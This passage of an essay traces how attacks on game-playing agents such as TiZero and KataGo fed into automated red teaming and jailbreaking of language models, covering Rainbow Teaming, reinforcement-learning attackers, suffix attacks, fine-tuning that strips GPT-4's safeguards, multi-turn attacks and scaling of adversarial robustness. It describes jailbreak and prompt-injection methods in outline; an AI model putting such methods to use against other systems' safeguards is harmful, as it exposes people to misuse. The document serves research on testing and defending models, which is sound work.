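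One method in the comparison, from Casper and colleagues, also rewarded variety, but in the target's answers. Hong and colleagues found that this did not make the prompts varied. The attacker could earn the reward by reusing old prompts that happened to draw different answers.

At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took a related approach in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first writes many different goals for the attacker, each with its own reward. The attacker then makes a series of attempts at a goal and is rewarded for succeeding in ways that differ from its earlier attempts. "Multi-step" refers to this series, in which the attacker takes its earlier attempts into account when choosing the next one. The researchers used the method to elicit harmful answers and to carry out prompt injection.

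Others turned to reinforcement learning to make an existing search more efficient. Earlier attacks had relied on genetic algorithms that changed prompts largely at random, so RLbreaker (2024) treated jailbreaking as a search problem and trained an agent to guide the search. The agent that Mohammedalamen and colleagues studied in May 2026 has a similar role. Their formal description of the task would suit a robot adversary, but both designs address a problem that jailbreak researchers already had.

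### From football to Rainbow Teaming

Quality-diversity search is the best-documented transfer from attacks on agents to attacks on language models, though it does not involve a trained attacker. It keeps the best solution found in each of many categories, so that the results are both strong and varied.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, January 2024) introduced MADRID, a method that looks for weaknesses in game-playing agents. It was tested on TiZero, a program that plays eleven-a-side simulated football and had trained for 45 days. Each test lasts 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. MADRID chooses only where the ball and the 20 outfield players start, and does not control the opposing team. Uesato and colleagues had limited their adversary in the same way in 2018, though the MADRID paper does not cite them.

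The search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. Samvelyan and colleagues divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and the program stores one starting position for each cell. At every step it picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and measures how badly TiZero plays from there. It stores the new position in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if TiZero plays better from the position already there. A successful position in one part of the pitch can therefore lead to successful positions elsewhere, and the researchers call these intermediate solutions stepping stones.

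A search for positions from which TiZero loses would mostly find hopeless ones, such as an opponent alone in front of the goal. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore searched for high regret, the gap between how well the best possible team would do from a position and how well TiZero does. Nobody knows the best possible team, so they used 51 reference teams, made up of 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programs. For a starting position θ, the estimate is

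regret(θ) = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B from that position, counting 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. If a weaker reference team scores against TiZero from a position where neither side scores when TiZero plays itself, the regret is 1, which shows that a better result was possible.

On random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was better than the reference teams. After the search, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions and scored in about 70%. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into their own goal, and could not stop an opponent who moved slowly with the ball. But the search can place players in formations that may never occur in a match, so these percentages do not measure how often TiZero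 would make such mistakes in normal play.

A month later, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied the same kind of search to language models. Its main archive is a grid of ten types of harm by ten styles of attack. At each step, the program selects a stored prompt and a cell to improve, favouring cells with weak prompts. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the cell, and the target model answers the new prompt. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt led to the more harmful answer.

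| | MADRID | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Target | TiZero | Llama 2, Llama 3 and other language models |
| What the search changes | Positions of the players and the ball | The text of a prompt |
| Categories | 160 ball positions, for each of 51 reference teams | 10 types of harm × 10 styles of attack |
| How it makes a new candidate | Random shifts in position | Rewriting by a language model |
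| When it assigns the category | After making the candidate | Before making the candidate |
| Measure of quality | Estimated regret | The judge's comparison of two answers |
| Length of a run | 5,000 steps | 2,000 steps |

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded against the smallest Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models tested, and 98% against two other models. Two classifiers, separate from the judge that chose which prompts to keep, measured success. This makes the figures more reliable than the judge's own scores would have been, although one of the classifiers influenced which cells the program tried to improve. On a sample of 100 prompt-answer pairs, the classifiers agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

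The results depend heavily on how the goal is defined. The archive's prompts only have to produce some harmful answer, or one of the right general type. Samvelyan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful tasks from a public benchmark. The benchmark's own classifier accepted 8 of them as successful, and a second classifier accepted 66. This was far below 92%, but still more than an earlier automated attack achieved in the same test.

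Rainbow Teaming has the same trade-off between success and variety that Perez and colleagues found. It uses a filter to discard any rewritten prompt that is too similar to its parent. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the prompts far more alike, because the search copied effective ones into many categories. Sorting prompts into categories therefore does not guarantee variety if one prompt can fit several of them.

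### What passed from one method to the other

The evidence that MADRID influenced Rainbow Teaming is about as strong as published papers can provide. In the December 2024 version of the Rainbow Teaming paper, Samvelyan and colleagues write that the method "takes direct inspiration from" MADRID, and they repeat the point in an appendix. Four of MADRID's five authors also worked on Rainbow Teaming. Both teams also ran the same kind of comparison to show that stepping stones matter. Each tested its method against a version that kept the grid but created every candidate from scratch, and this version did worse in both cases.

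Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), covers the two projects in successive chapters, one on diagnosing the robustness of reinforcement learning agents and the next on diagnosing and improving that of language models. According to Samvelyan, Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models, so the transfer from reinforcement learning to language models also affected a widely used product.

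The idea of regret applies less well to language models. In their appendix, Samvelyan and colleagues argue that a prompt's quality in Rainbow Teaming coincides with regret, because a harmful answer implies that another prompt would have drawn a less harmful one. The comparison is loose because regret in football separates avoidable mistakes from hopeless positions. A language model can always refuse, so every harmful answer is avoidable and regret measures little more than harm.

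A side experiment with trivia questions is a closer parallel. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for questions that a small Llama 2 model answered wrongly and used a larger version to provide better answers. The larger model served the same purpose as MADRID's reference teams, except that it was stronger than the target.

MADRID attacks a reinforcement learning agent without training an opponent, so it is not an adversarial policy. Samvelyan and colleagues discuss Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo mainly as a contrast, describing it as dependent on reinforcement learning and computationally intensive search. They present MADRID as faster and more general. They do not cite Gleave and colleagues' 2019 paper on the robot attack, and the Rainbow Teaming paper cites neither that paper nor the one on KataGo.

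Michael Dennis, a co-author of both papers on adversarial policies, had also worked with Samvelyan on MAESTRO, a 2023 method for training robust game-playing agents, so lack of contact cannot explain these omissions. The MADRID paper cites earlier work led by Dennis to support using regret.

The connection with MADRID shows how Samvelyan and colleagues came to use quality-diversity search for red teaming, but another team could have got there from work on creative writing. In 2023, Bradley and colleagues used the same kind of search with language models to produce varied creative writing. Samvelyan and colleagues call this the closest earlier work of its kind, and note that it stored a model's outputs, whereas their method stores the prompts that cause them.

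All of these borrowings are techniques. Hong and colleagues took an exploration method from reinforcement learning, and Rainbow Teaming borrowed a search method. Neither relied on any result about how trained agents fail, and Rainbow Teaming would work the same way without the finding that TiZero could be led to shoot into its own goal.

Research on adversarial policies had found that an attacker can beat a far more capable victim, which would have been useful for red teamers to know. Perez and colleagues could have used this finding when they set the 7-billion-parameter Gopher against a chatbot 40 times its size. They explained that they used a small model because it costs less to run, and did not mention the robots in adversarial-policy research that had won by lying on the ground.

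## Careers and researchers' own accounts

Researchers can carry an idea from one field to another without citing its source. Several people who attacked game-playing agents went on to attack language models, and some have explained why in interviews.

| Researcher | Work on agents | Work on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Simulated robots (2019), Go (2022) | GPT-4 (December 2023) and later models |
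| Kellin Pelrine | Go (2022) | GPT-4 (December 2023) |
| Tom Tseng | Go (2022), defences in Go (June 2024) | Robustness of models of different sizes (July 2024) |
| Stephen Casper | Simulated football (September 2022) | GPT-2 (September 2022), automated red teaming (June 2023) |
| Wenbo Guo | Two-player games (2021) | RLbreaker (2024) |
| Mikayel Samvelyan | MADRID (January 2024) | Rainbow Teaming (February 2024) |

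Perez and colleagues published in February 2022, before any of the work in the right-hand column, so automated red teaming did not begin when one of these researchers changed fields. The researchers who moved may still have shaped what came later. Career changes are also weaker evidence of influence than they look, because researchers of all kinds turned to language models after ChatGPT's release, and someone who switched in 2023 may only have followed the attention and the funding.

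### From Go to GPT-4

Before his doctorate, Gleave worked for trading firms, and at one hedge fund he devised a strategy for trading futures. That experience may be the source of the 2019 adversarial policies paper's example of a trader who places misleading orders. He studied under Stuart Russell at Berkeley from 2017 to 2022, and in January 2022 he became chief executive of FAR.AI, a non-profit he co-founded to research AI safety.

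According to FAR.AI's profile page *Adam Gleave*, his first paper on attacking a language model came out in December 2023, 22 months after the one by Perez and colleagues. His team examined three new features of OpenAI's GPT-4 API. Fine-tuning the model on as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove its core safeguards. The team also used prompt injection to take over the feature that lets the model search documents.

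Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned to beat KataGo by hand, was the paper's first author. Tseng, who had worked on the Go attack, led a study of defences in Go that appeared in June 2024. He was also a co-author of FAR.AI's study of language-model robustness, which appeared five weeks later, so the same small group was working on both subjects at once.

The researchers did not bring the Go method to the GPT-4 project, where nobody trained an opponent to beat the model. Gleave discussed the project in March 2024 on Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Exploitable by Default*. He said that faults in GPT-4 were easy to find because if one kind of attack failed after a day's work, there were a hundred others to try.

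A research question moved from Go to language models. In an April 2023 lecture, Gleave listed three next steps after the Go attack, including finding out how a system's strength and exploitability change with more training. Eleven months later, he told Labenz that a main project at FAR.AI was to measure how the robustness of language models changes with scale, which he believed nobody had investigated for large models. The study co-written by Tseng followed in July 2024. However, the question did not originate in Go. Language-model researchers already used such measurements, called scaling laws, to forecast how capable larger models would be, and Gleave cited their usefulness as his reason for wanting the same for robustness.

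### One attacker for football and GPT-2

The clearest case of research on adversarial policies extending to language models is *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, published in September 2022, seven months after the paper by Perez and colleagues and two months before ChatGPT. Casper, Killian and colleagues trained attackers against football-playing agents and GPT-2, and described both within one formal framework.

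They started from the one-player problem of Gleave and colleagues and gave the attacker white-box access. Its policy σ(a | s) became

σ(a | s, m(s)),

where m(s) is information from inside the victim's network at that moment. This could include the victim's activations, the probabilities of its next actions, or its estimate of its own future reward. The last of these helps because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, so an attacker can estimate its own prospects by reversing the sign.

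In simulated football, the researchers trained attackers against 20 victims for 50 million steps each. Attackers that could see the victim's activations did as well after 5 million steps as black-box attackers after 50 million.

For GPT-2, each episode lasted a single step. The model wrote ten tokens, the attacker altered the activations in one of the model's inner layers, and the model continued the text. A classifier scored the continuation for toxicity, and PPO trained the attacker to raise the score. White-box attackers learned faster than black-box ones, but the two kinds were about equally successful by the end of training, and the researchers called the improvement modest. Even the attackers labelled black-box could change the model's activations, which ordinary chatbot users cannot do. GPT-2 also lacked safety training, so the experiment differed considerably from a jailbreak.

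It is strong evidence of influence, however. The researchers cite the 2019 paper on adversarial policies where they explain their method, state that their black-box attackers use the same threat model, and thank Gleave for discussions. They also cite five papers that altered activations to make text classifiers more robust, so that idea came at least partly from language research. Their 63 references do not include the red-teaming paper by Perez and colleagues, although their title contains the words "red teaming", so researchers in each field evidently left out work from the other.

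Casper's June 2023 paper on training an attacker to write prompts, "Explore, Establish, Exploit", cites no work on adversarial policies, though he had discussed the subject a month earlier on the AI safety podcast AXRP. When the host brought up the Go attack, Casper said he was very excited by it because it suggested that systems that seem superhuman may still have silly weaknesses (Filan, 2023). He therefore left out work that he knew and thought well of, perhaps because he considered papers on prompts closer to what he was doing.

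Casper and colleagues ended the football paper by recommending more research on attacking language models through their activations, and on training models to resist such attacks. In 2024, Casper helped to develop a defence of this kind, latent adversarial training. He recalls in the talk *Powering Up Capability Evaluations* that researchers at Scale AI, a data company, were red-teaming the defence within a month of its release. The recommendation and the defence share an author and a technique, so this adversarial-policy paper probably did contribute to the defence for language models. But the earlier research on text classifiers could have led someone to the same defence without the football paper.

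By then, most of Casper's work concerned language models. His posts on the forum LessWrong, under the name scasper, include a November 2023 paper on jailbreaks that transfer between models. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) wrote that he was motivated by how language models remain good at things their developers try hard to make them bad at. According to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, he completed his doctorate at MIT, spent a period at the UK AI Security Institute, and became an assistant professor at Harvard. FAR.AI's pages for Gleave and for *Stephen Casper* both list STACK, a 2025 attack on the layers of filters that companies place around their models.

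### Guo, Samvelyan and Toyer

Wenbo Guo's career is the best evidence that the skill of training attackers by reinforcement learning passed from research on adversarial policies to research on jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues cite two 2021 papers on adversarial policies that he co-wrote, one of them presented at the USENIX Security conference. Three years later he co-wrote RLbreaker, which trains an agent to guide the search for jailbreaks. He had already trained attackers against fixed victims, so he did not have to learn the approach from language-model research. However, the stated reason for using reinforcement learning in RLbreaker was that earlier jailbreak searches were inefficient, which would also have been apparent to researchers who had never worked on games.

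With Samvelyan there is less to infer, because he and his colleagues wrote that MADRID directly inspired Rainbow Teaming.

Sam Toyer was in the same Berkeley group as Gleave, and the two worked together on imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying demonstrations. Toyer studied how well the resulting policies generalise to new situations. He later led Tensor Trust, a 2023 study of prompt injection. His background in reinforcement learning may have made him interested in robustness, but instead of training an attacker, he collected attacks from an online game in which players tried to break through one another's defences.

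### Contacts at DeepMind

Personal contact could have influenced the first automated red teaming, although none of these researchers took part in it. Geoffrey Irving supervised Perez and colleagues' project at DeepMind. Gleave worked with Irving as an intern there from January to May 2021, about nine months before the project was published, so Irving very likely knew of Gleave's best-known paper. Gleave had also interned at DeepMind in 2019, working with Jan Leike, who had co-written "AI Safety Gridworlds".

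Gleave and Irving's joint paper is on a different subject, measuring how uncertain a reward model is when it judges language. Gleave's 2019 internship also produced a paper on reward functions. The selected talks on his curriculum vitae include one at DeepMind in September 2019 on evaluating reward models. The listed talks on adversarial policies from 2019 and 2020 were at Oxford and at EPFL, a Swiss university. DeepMind seems to have valued him mainly as a specialist in reward learning. Irving also had his own experience of training language models by reinforcement learning, so he did not need Gleave to suggest it.

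Perez and colleagues thank Jonathan Uesato in their paper, as do Ziegler and colleagues in theirs. Uesato had led the 2018 search for rare failures in a racing car and a humanoid. An acknowledgement shows that people were in contact before publication and that the researchers thought the help worth recording, but it rarely shows what they discussed or whether the help came early enough to affect the design. Uesato could have suggested searching for failures as he had done with the humanoid, or he could have corrected a paragraph in a finished draft.

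The method can sometimes show which is more likely. Perez and colleagues used neither the failure predictor nor the reweighted estimates from Uesato's 2018 study, so their acknowledgement of him shows only that he had an opportunity to influence the project. Casper and colleagues cite Gleave's work and use his threat model in their football paper, which already makes his influence likely, and their thanks to him support that conclusion.

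### Researchers from other fields, and users

The people behind the optimised suffix came from other fields. Nicholas Carlini became known for breaking defences other researchers had proposed for image classifiers. *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, covers how he gets around such defences and how he quickly defeated one meant to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of a language model. Zico Kolter, who worked with him on the suffix attack, had developed provable defences for image classifiers, and Matt Fredrikson had studied security and privacy. Eric Wallace, who had led the 2019 work on universal triggers, came from language processing. These backgrounds fit a method that combines image attacks with token searches from language research.

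Florian Tramèr's career shows how image research could lead to both fields. In 2017 he wrote a paper on the transfer of adversarial examples with Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who helped Sandy Huang attack Atari agents the same year. TWIML AI's *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Agents with Sandy Huang & Ian Goodfellow* describes the Atari work as lying where adversarial attacks and reinforcement learning meet. Tramèr later co-wrote the June 2023 paper about attacking safety-trained models with Carlini. Goodfellow and Papernot thus connect an early attack on agents with a later attack on language models, as would be expected if both fields grew out of image research without either having to influence the other.

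In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) introduces Ziegler, who led the injury-classifier project, as a former engineer on OpenAI's alignment team.

Many jailbreaks came from users with no research background, and researchers later learned of some of their techniques. For its 2026 security leaderboard, which compares the safeguards of leading models, FAR.AI collected public jailbreaks, added some of its own and tested combinations. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said it had surprised him, as a machine learning researcher, that "a lot of the most effective techniques aren't technical at all", and he compared them to deceiving a gullible person. His surprise suggests that years of work on adversarial policies had not prepared him for how jailbreaks work. He also cited Cambridge University research which found that the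 terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots, so people can evidently learn and teach jailbreaking without help from the research literature.

### What Gleave has said, and when

Gleave's most useful account dates from December 2020, before he had any successes in language-model research to explain. He told Filan (2020) that he had begun the robot project out of frustration with how people tested reinforcement learning. He said control engineers tried to prove that a system would work, while researchers in his own field trained an agent and checked whether it seemed to behave well. He thought looking for the worst case, as security specialists do, would be a better test.

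Gleave also explained how the method came about, which the published paper does not. His co-author Michael Dennis kept trying to train an adversary from scratch with a reward only for winning. Gleave expected this to fail because nothing would guide the adversary towards its first wins against an already strong victim, and he was surprised when it worked. Training an attacker only on a final score is the feature of the 2019 work that most resembles later red teaming, and it owed a good deal to Dennis's persistence.

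In the same conversation, he called for automated testing in the style of "fuzzing", in which programmers feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Perez and colleagues built something close to this for chatbots 14 months later, but both could have taken the idea from software security, where fuzzing was a standard technique. Gleave said he had received many emails and questions about his work and suspected that other teams were pursuing it, though he knew of no published follow-up. The conversation did not cover language models.

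Filan asked whether research on existing agents would still matter if future AI systems were very different. Gleave answered that fields are often "quite path dependent". He said today's doctoral students would carry what they had learned into later research, so an awareness of surprising failures might outlast adversarial policies themselves. He was predicting an influence through people and attitudes, even if nobody reused the method. The prediction fits what happened at FAR.AI, but he ran that organisation and could make it come true there. Casper's football paper supports the prediction better, because Casper was at another university and chose the subject himself.

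In a March 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave compared the Go attack with later results on language models. He observed that attacks developed on KataGo had worked against other Go programs, and that the suffixes of Zou and colleagues had similarly worked against commercial chatbots. He presented these as two examples of the same weakness and did not suggest that the Go attack had led to the suffixes, although it had appeared eight months earlier. A researcher who wanted credit for jailbreak research would probably have described them differently, which makes his account more believable. However, he made the comparison in passing and was not answering a question about influence.

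He found the lesson from Go worrying for language models, because defenders had struggled to protect a program that plays on a small board with fixed rules, and free text gives an attacker far more room. But he also named reasons for hope unrelated to Go. Text consists of separate tokens, and a short passage can take fewer forms than an image of comparable size.

His view had changed by 2026. He told Labenz that he had spent much of his career arguing that attackers had the advantage, but now thought defenders could win, at least when an attacker needs long and detailed help from a language model. The model has to understand the harmful purpose and keep helping for thousands of tokens while other programs monitor for misuse. He contrasted this with fooling an image classifier, where a little noise is enough to change a label. His view had probably begun to change earlier, since a September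 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Full-Stack AI Safety*, is subtitled "Why Defense-in-Depth Might Work".

In the 2026 interview, Gleave said he had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade. His first paper on it came out seven years earlier, in 2019, and in 2020 he had agreed with Filan that his previous work was on other subjects. Rounding seven years up to ten does little harm, but it shows how people can remember their careers as more continuous than they were. Someone who now tests chatbots might similarly remember an early project as the start of a plan.

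Gleave also has interests to protect. FAR.AI, which he founded, publishes the leaderboard and gives grants for safety research, so it benefits if people believe that he saw the problem early and that the problem still matters. His admission that he had been too pessimistic is more credible because it counts against his earlier judgement, but it is not entirely disinterested, because a ranking of safeguards is most useful when some of them work.

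The interviewers belong to the same circle. Filan had once supervised Casper as an intern, and he referred to FAR.AI's researchers as colleagues. People in that circle are more likely than outsiders to know about adversarial policies and see their relevance to chatbots. Gleave and Casper can say what they hoped their own work would lead to, but only the people who built the first attacks on chatbots, such as Perez and Zou, could say what they had read before designing them.

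## The same questions tested in both fields

Researchers who study game-playing agents and those who study language models have run similar experiments to test whether training a model against an attack protects it and whether more capable models are harder to attack. If the results match, the later team may have followed the earlier one, or the two may have independently found the same weakness in neural networks.

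### Retraining robots and Go programs

A simple defence is to retrain the victim against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the runner in "You Shall Not Pass". They retrained one version only against the adversarial blocker, and another against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode. The adversary then won only about 10% of episodes against both versions.

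Both runners also became worse at the original game. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. The one with mixed training lost to the normal blocker in 57% of episodes, up from 48%.

New adversaries still beat the retrained runners, and could beat the original runner too, but they did so by lying flat on the ground and tripping them. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it. The researchers found this change encouraging because it suggested that retraining had protected the runner from attacks that rely purely on confusing it. They proposed training victims against a growing pool of adversaries.

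In Go, Wang and colleagues first defended KataGo with a rule that required no training. The rule ended the passing attack by allowing KataGo to pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory it could no longer lose. It did not change how the network judged positions, and the ring attack exploited that judgement.

KataGo's developers then tried to correct that judgement by adding hand-made examples of the ring attack to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo against it. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which may make a large ring hard to recognise,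 while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

| Victim | Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runner | Retraining against one adversary | At least as high as before |
| KataGo | Rule against early passing | 97% |
| KataGo | Training on hand-made positions | 91% |
| KataGo | Nine rounds of retraining | 81% |
| New Go program | Vision transformer | 78% |

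Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks in Go were still variations on the ring. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the examples it was shown without learning the general principle, even though Go has fixed rules and KataGo plays far better than any human. The transformer result suggests that convolution was not the only cause of the weakness.

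The influence among the three studies of agents is clear, because Gleave worked on all of them and the Go defences were a direct response to the Go attack. Gleave and colleagues say their retraining defence was inspired by earlier work on adversarial training, including experiments in which an adversary pushed a robot or changed the friction of the floor.

### Language models and attackers that adapt

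The closest counterpart to these experiments is in FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). The study used two families of open models, Pythia in ten sizes from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 in sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

The researchers turned most of these models into classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing text. The six classification tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and deciding in which of two conversations a chatbot was less harmful. An attack succeeded if the model labelled an example correctly at first but wrongly after the attacker added text. Using classification avoided having to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, and it let the researchers compare models too small to hold a conversation. A seventh task used chat models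 and harmful questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

The main attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the input. One chose the tokens at random, another used the white-box suffix search of Zou and colleagues, and a third, called BEAST, built the string token by token without gradients. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current version of the model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. They strengthened the attack with each round. The procedure resembles the repeated retraining of KataGo.

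The defence worked better than it had on the robots. Within five rounds, the success rate of the suffix attack fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The attack optimises a new suffix for each input, so the retrained model faced new attacks rather than strings it had learned to recognise. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas retraining had made the runners worse against a normal blocker.

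The protection weakened as attacks differed more from those used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of the input, then tested them with strings inserted elsewhere. The larger models kept most of their protection when the string came 90% of the way through the input, but no model of any size was reliably protected when it came at the beginning. Similarly, in Go, a victim trained on some ring attacks remained vulnerable to other versions.

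Attackers can also adapt to a commercial chatbot's replies by reading a refusal and rephrasing the request. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models, in which the technology company Cisco compared about 30,000 single prompts with nearly 7,000 attacks over several turns.

| Model | Success rate, single prompt | Success rate, several turns |
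|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |

Most of the models were more vulnerable in conversation than to single prompts, but Amazon's three Nova models were the reverse. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, at about 8%. Testing with single prompts can therefore rank models wrongly as well as underestimate the danger. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in finding such gaps, and the figures come from a press account of its study.

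These attackers adapted to a model's answers during a conversation, while the new robot and Go adversaries adapted to a victim whose defences had changed. The second kind of adaptation is closer to what happens when outside testers examine a new model. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than OpenAI's earlier o3 against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI's testers still got past all of the real-time safeguards, and OpenAI dealt with the fault before release. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and repair such faults, describes attackers and defenders as evolving together.

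None of this requires knowledge of Go. A company that repairs a chatbot and asks testers to try again will find that old attacks fail and new ones succeed. In their survey of related research, Howe and colleagues include the robot attack in a list of systems with adversarial examples, but they do not credit it for their training procedure, which follows the usual pattern of adversarial training from image research.

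### Larger and more capable models

In September 2022, two months before the paper on the KataGo attack, Ganguli and colleagues released a study that tested whether larger language models are more robust. Crowdworkers attacked models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The study compared four kinds of model: a plain language model, one given written instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that generated several answers and kept the least harmful, and one trained with RLHF.

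Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, so the result concerns training as much as size. The other three kinds showed no clear change. The models that selected among several answers were the hardest to attack overall, but often because they were evasive. Howe and colleagues describe the result in one place as a weak correlation between size and robustness, and in another as larger models being generally harder to attack, without mentioning in either that the trend appeared in only one of the four kinds. They also point out that three sizes are too few to establish a trend with confidence.

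Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that capability can create weaknesses. They found a way to disguise requests that got past GPT-4's safeguards but failed on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not understand the disguised text. A model that learns to read more kinds of text can receive harmful requests in more forms. They concluded that scaling alone would not solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

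Wei and colleagues' explanation does not fit KataGo's weakness. The adversary did not exploit a skill that weaker programs lacked, and an amateur can see that a ring of stones is in danger. Both papers nevertheless warn against relying on capability for protection.

Testing more model sizes, Howe and colleagues found that the effect of size depends on the task. On film reviews, the suffix attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a simple task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 classifiers showed smaller differences between sizes, which the researchers thought might partly reflect their narrower range of sizes and very large training set.

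The Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, became steadily more robust with size, as Ganguli and colleagues found for models trained with RLHF. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example of an attack, so size helps once a model has been trained to resist.

Both fields have also tested more thinking time, another form of capability. KataGo lost less often when it searched more positions. Help Net Security reports that 88% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as many with it on. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zaremba and colleagues as suggesting that additional computation at the time of use can reliably make language models more robust. KataGo and Grok still had a large weakness with the extra thinking time.

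### The cost of attack and defence

A success rate at one attack strength says little about what happens when both sides spend more. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how success changes with the attacker's computation. They worked with the odds of success, which are ρ/(1 − ρ) for a success rate ρ. If the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation κ, then

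ρ/(1 − ρ) = c · κᵃ,

where c and a are constants. When success is rare, the odds and the success rate are nearly equal, so a describes how quickly extra computation pays off. With a = 1, doubling the computation roughly doubles a small success rate. With a = 0.5, the attacker has to spend four times as much for the same gain. Success rose smoothly with computation against both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

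They then plotted attack against defence. The horizontal axis shows how much computation the defender has spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows how much an attacker needs in order to succeed 2% of the time. Both scales are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. Along a line with slope s, the attack computation A and the defence computation D are related by

A = k · Dˢ,

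where k is a constant for that model.

With a slope of 1, doubling the compute used for defence doubles the compute needed for attack. All the measured slopes were below 1, so the compute needed for attack grew more slowly than the compute used for defence. In a hypothetical case with a slope of 0.6, when the defender doubles its training compute, the attacker needs 2⁰·⁶, or about 1.5, times as much compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the attacker also doubles its compute, it has about a third more than it needs and will succeed more often. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, while the attacker needs only 64 times as much.

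The slope describes only how attack and defence compute grow relative to each other, so a slope below 1 does not mean that an attack takes less compute than the defence. The defender also trains only once, while the plot shows the attacker's compute for a single input.

The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, which favours the defender. One reason is that these attacks run the model repeatedly, and a larger model takes more compute to run. In the invented example, suppose moving to a larger model raises k fourfold while the slope stays at 0.6. To gain as much with the smaller model, the defender would need about ten times more compute for adversarial training, because 10⁰·⁶ is about 4. Howe and colleagues concluded that attackers have the advantage at any given model size, but that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

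That conclusion depends on extending the trend well beyond the models they tested. Their plot also counts only adversarial training as defence, so it omits the resources needed to build the larger model. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. On the other hand, companies combine several defences, and the researchers noted that a more efficient method of adversarial training might change the slopes. Their example was latent adversarial training, which Casper helped develop after his work on football-playing agents.

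### Whether the Go result motivated the scaling study

Howe and colleagues write in their introduction that earlier results "tell an uncertain story", since larger models and more data had improved robustness in computer vision, while even superhuman reinforcement learning systems had remained vulnerable to simple attacks. They cite the Go attack for the second point. It helped them argue that the question was open, but they do not name it as the reason for the project. They say they undertook the project because both attackers and defenders will have more computation in future, and because nobody has found a reliable defence after more than a decade of research.

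Most of the specific work they drew on was research on language models. They based two tasks on Tensor Trust, Toyer's study of prompt injection, and on a test of whether language models follow simple rules. They took the method for the harmful questions from an existing jailbreak benchmark. On the balance between attack and defence, they cite a 2021 chapter by Garfinkel and Dafoe in a book on emerging technologies and international stability. They also thank Daniel Ziegler, who led the injury-classifier project, for a conversation that helped focus an earlier version on scaling.

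The people involved still linked the project to the Go research. Gleave advised it throughout, and Howe began it in June 2023, two months after the lecture in which Gleave had named the question as a next step. Tseng's name on both papers is weaker evidence of a link than it seems. According to the paper's list of contributions, he joined in August 2024, after his own study of Go defences had come out, so he did not help design the original experiments.

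The Go result probably encouraged FAR.AI to study robustness at different scales, given Gleave's involvement and the citation. But the experiment would have made sense without it, because Ganguli and colleagues had already compared three sizes of language model, and a team that wanted a clearer answer would naturally test more sizes.

### Language-model safeguards in 2026

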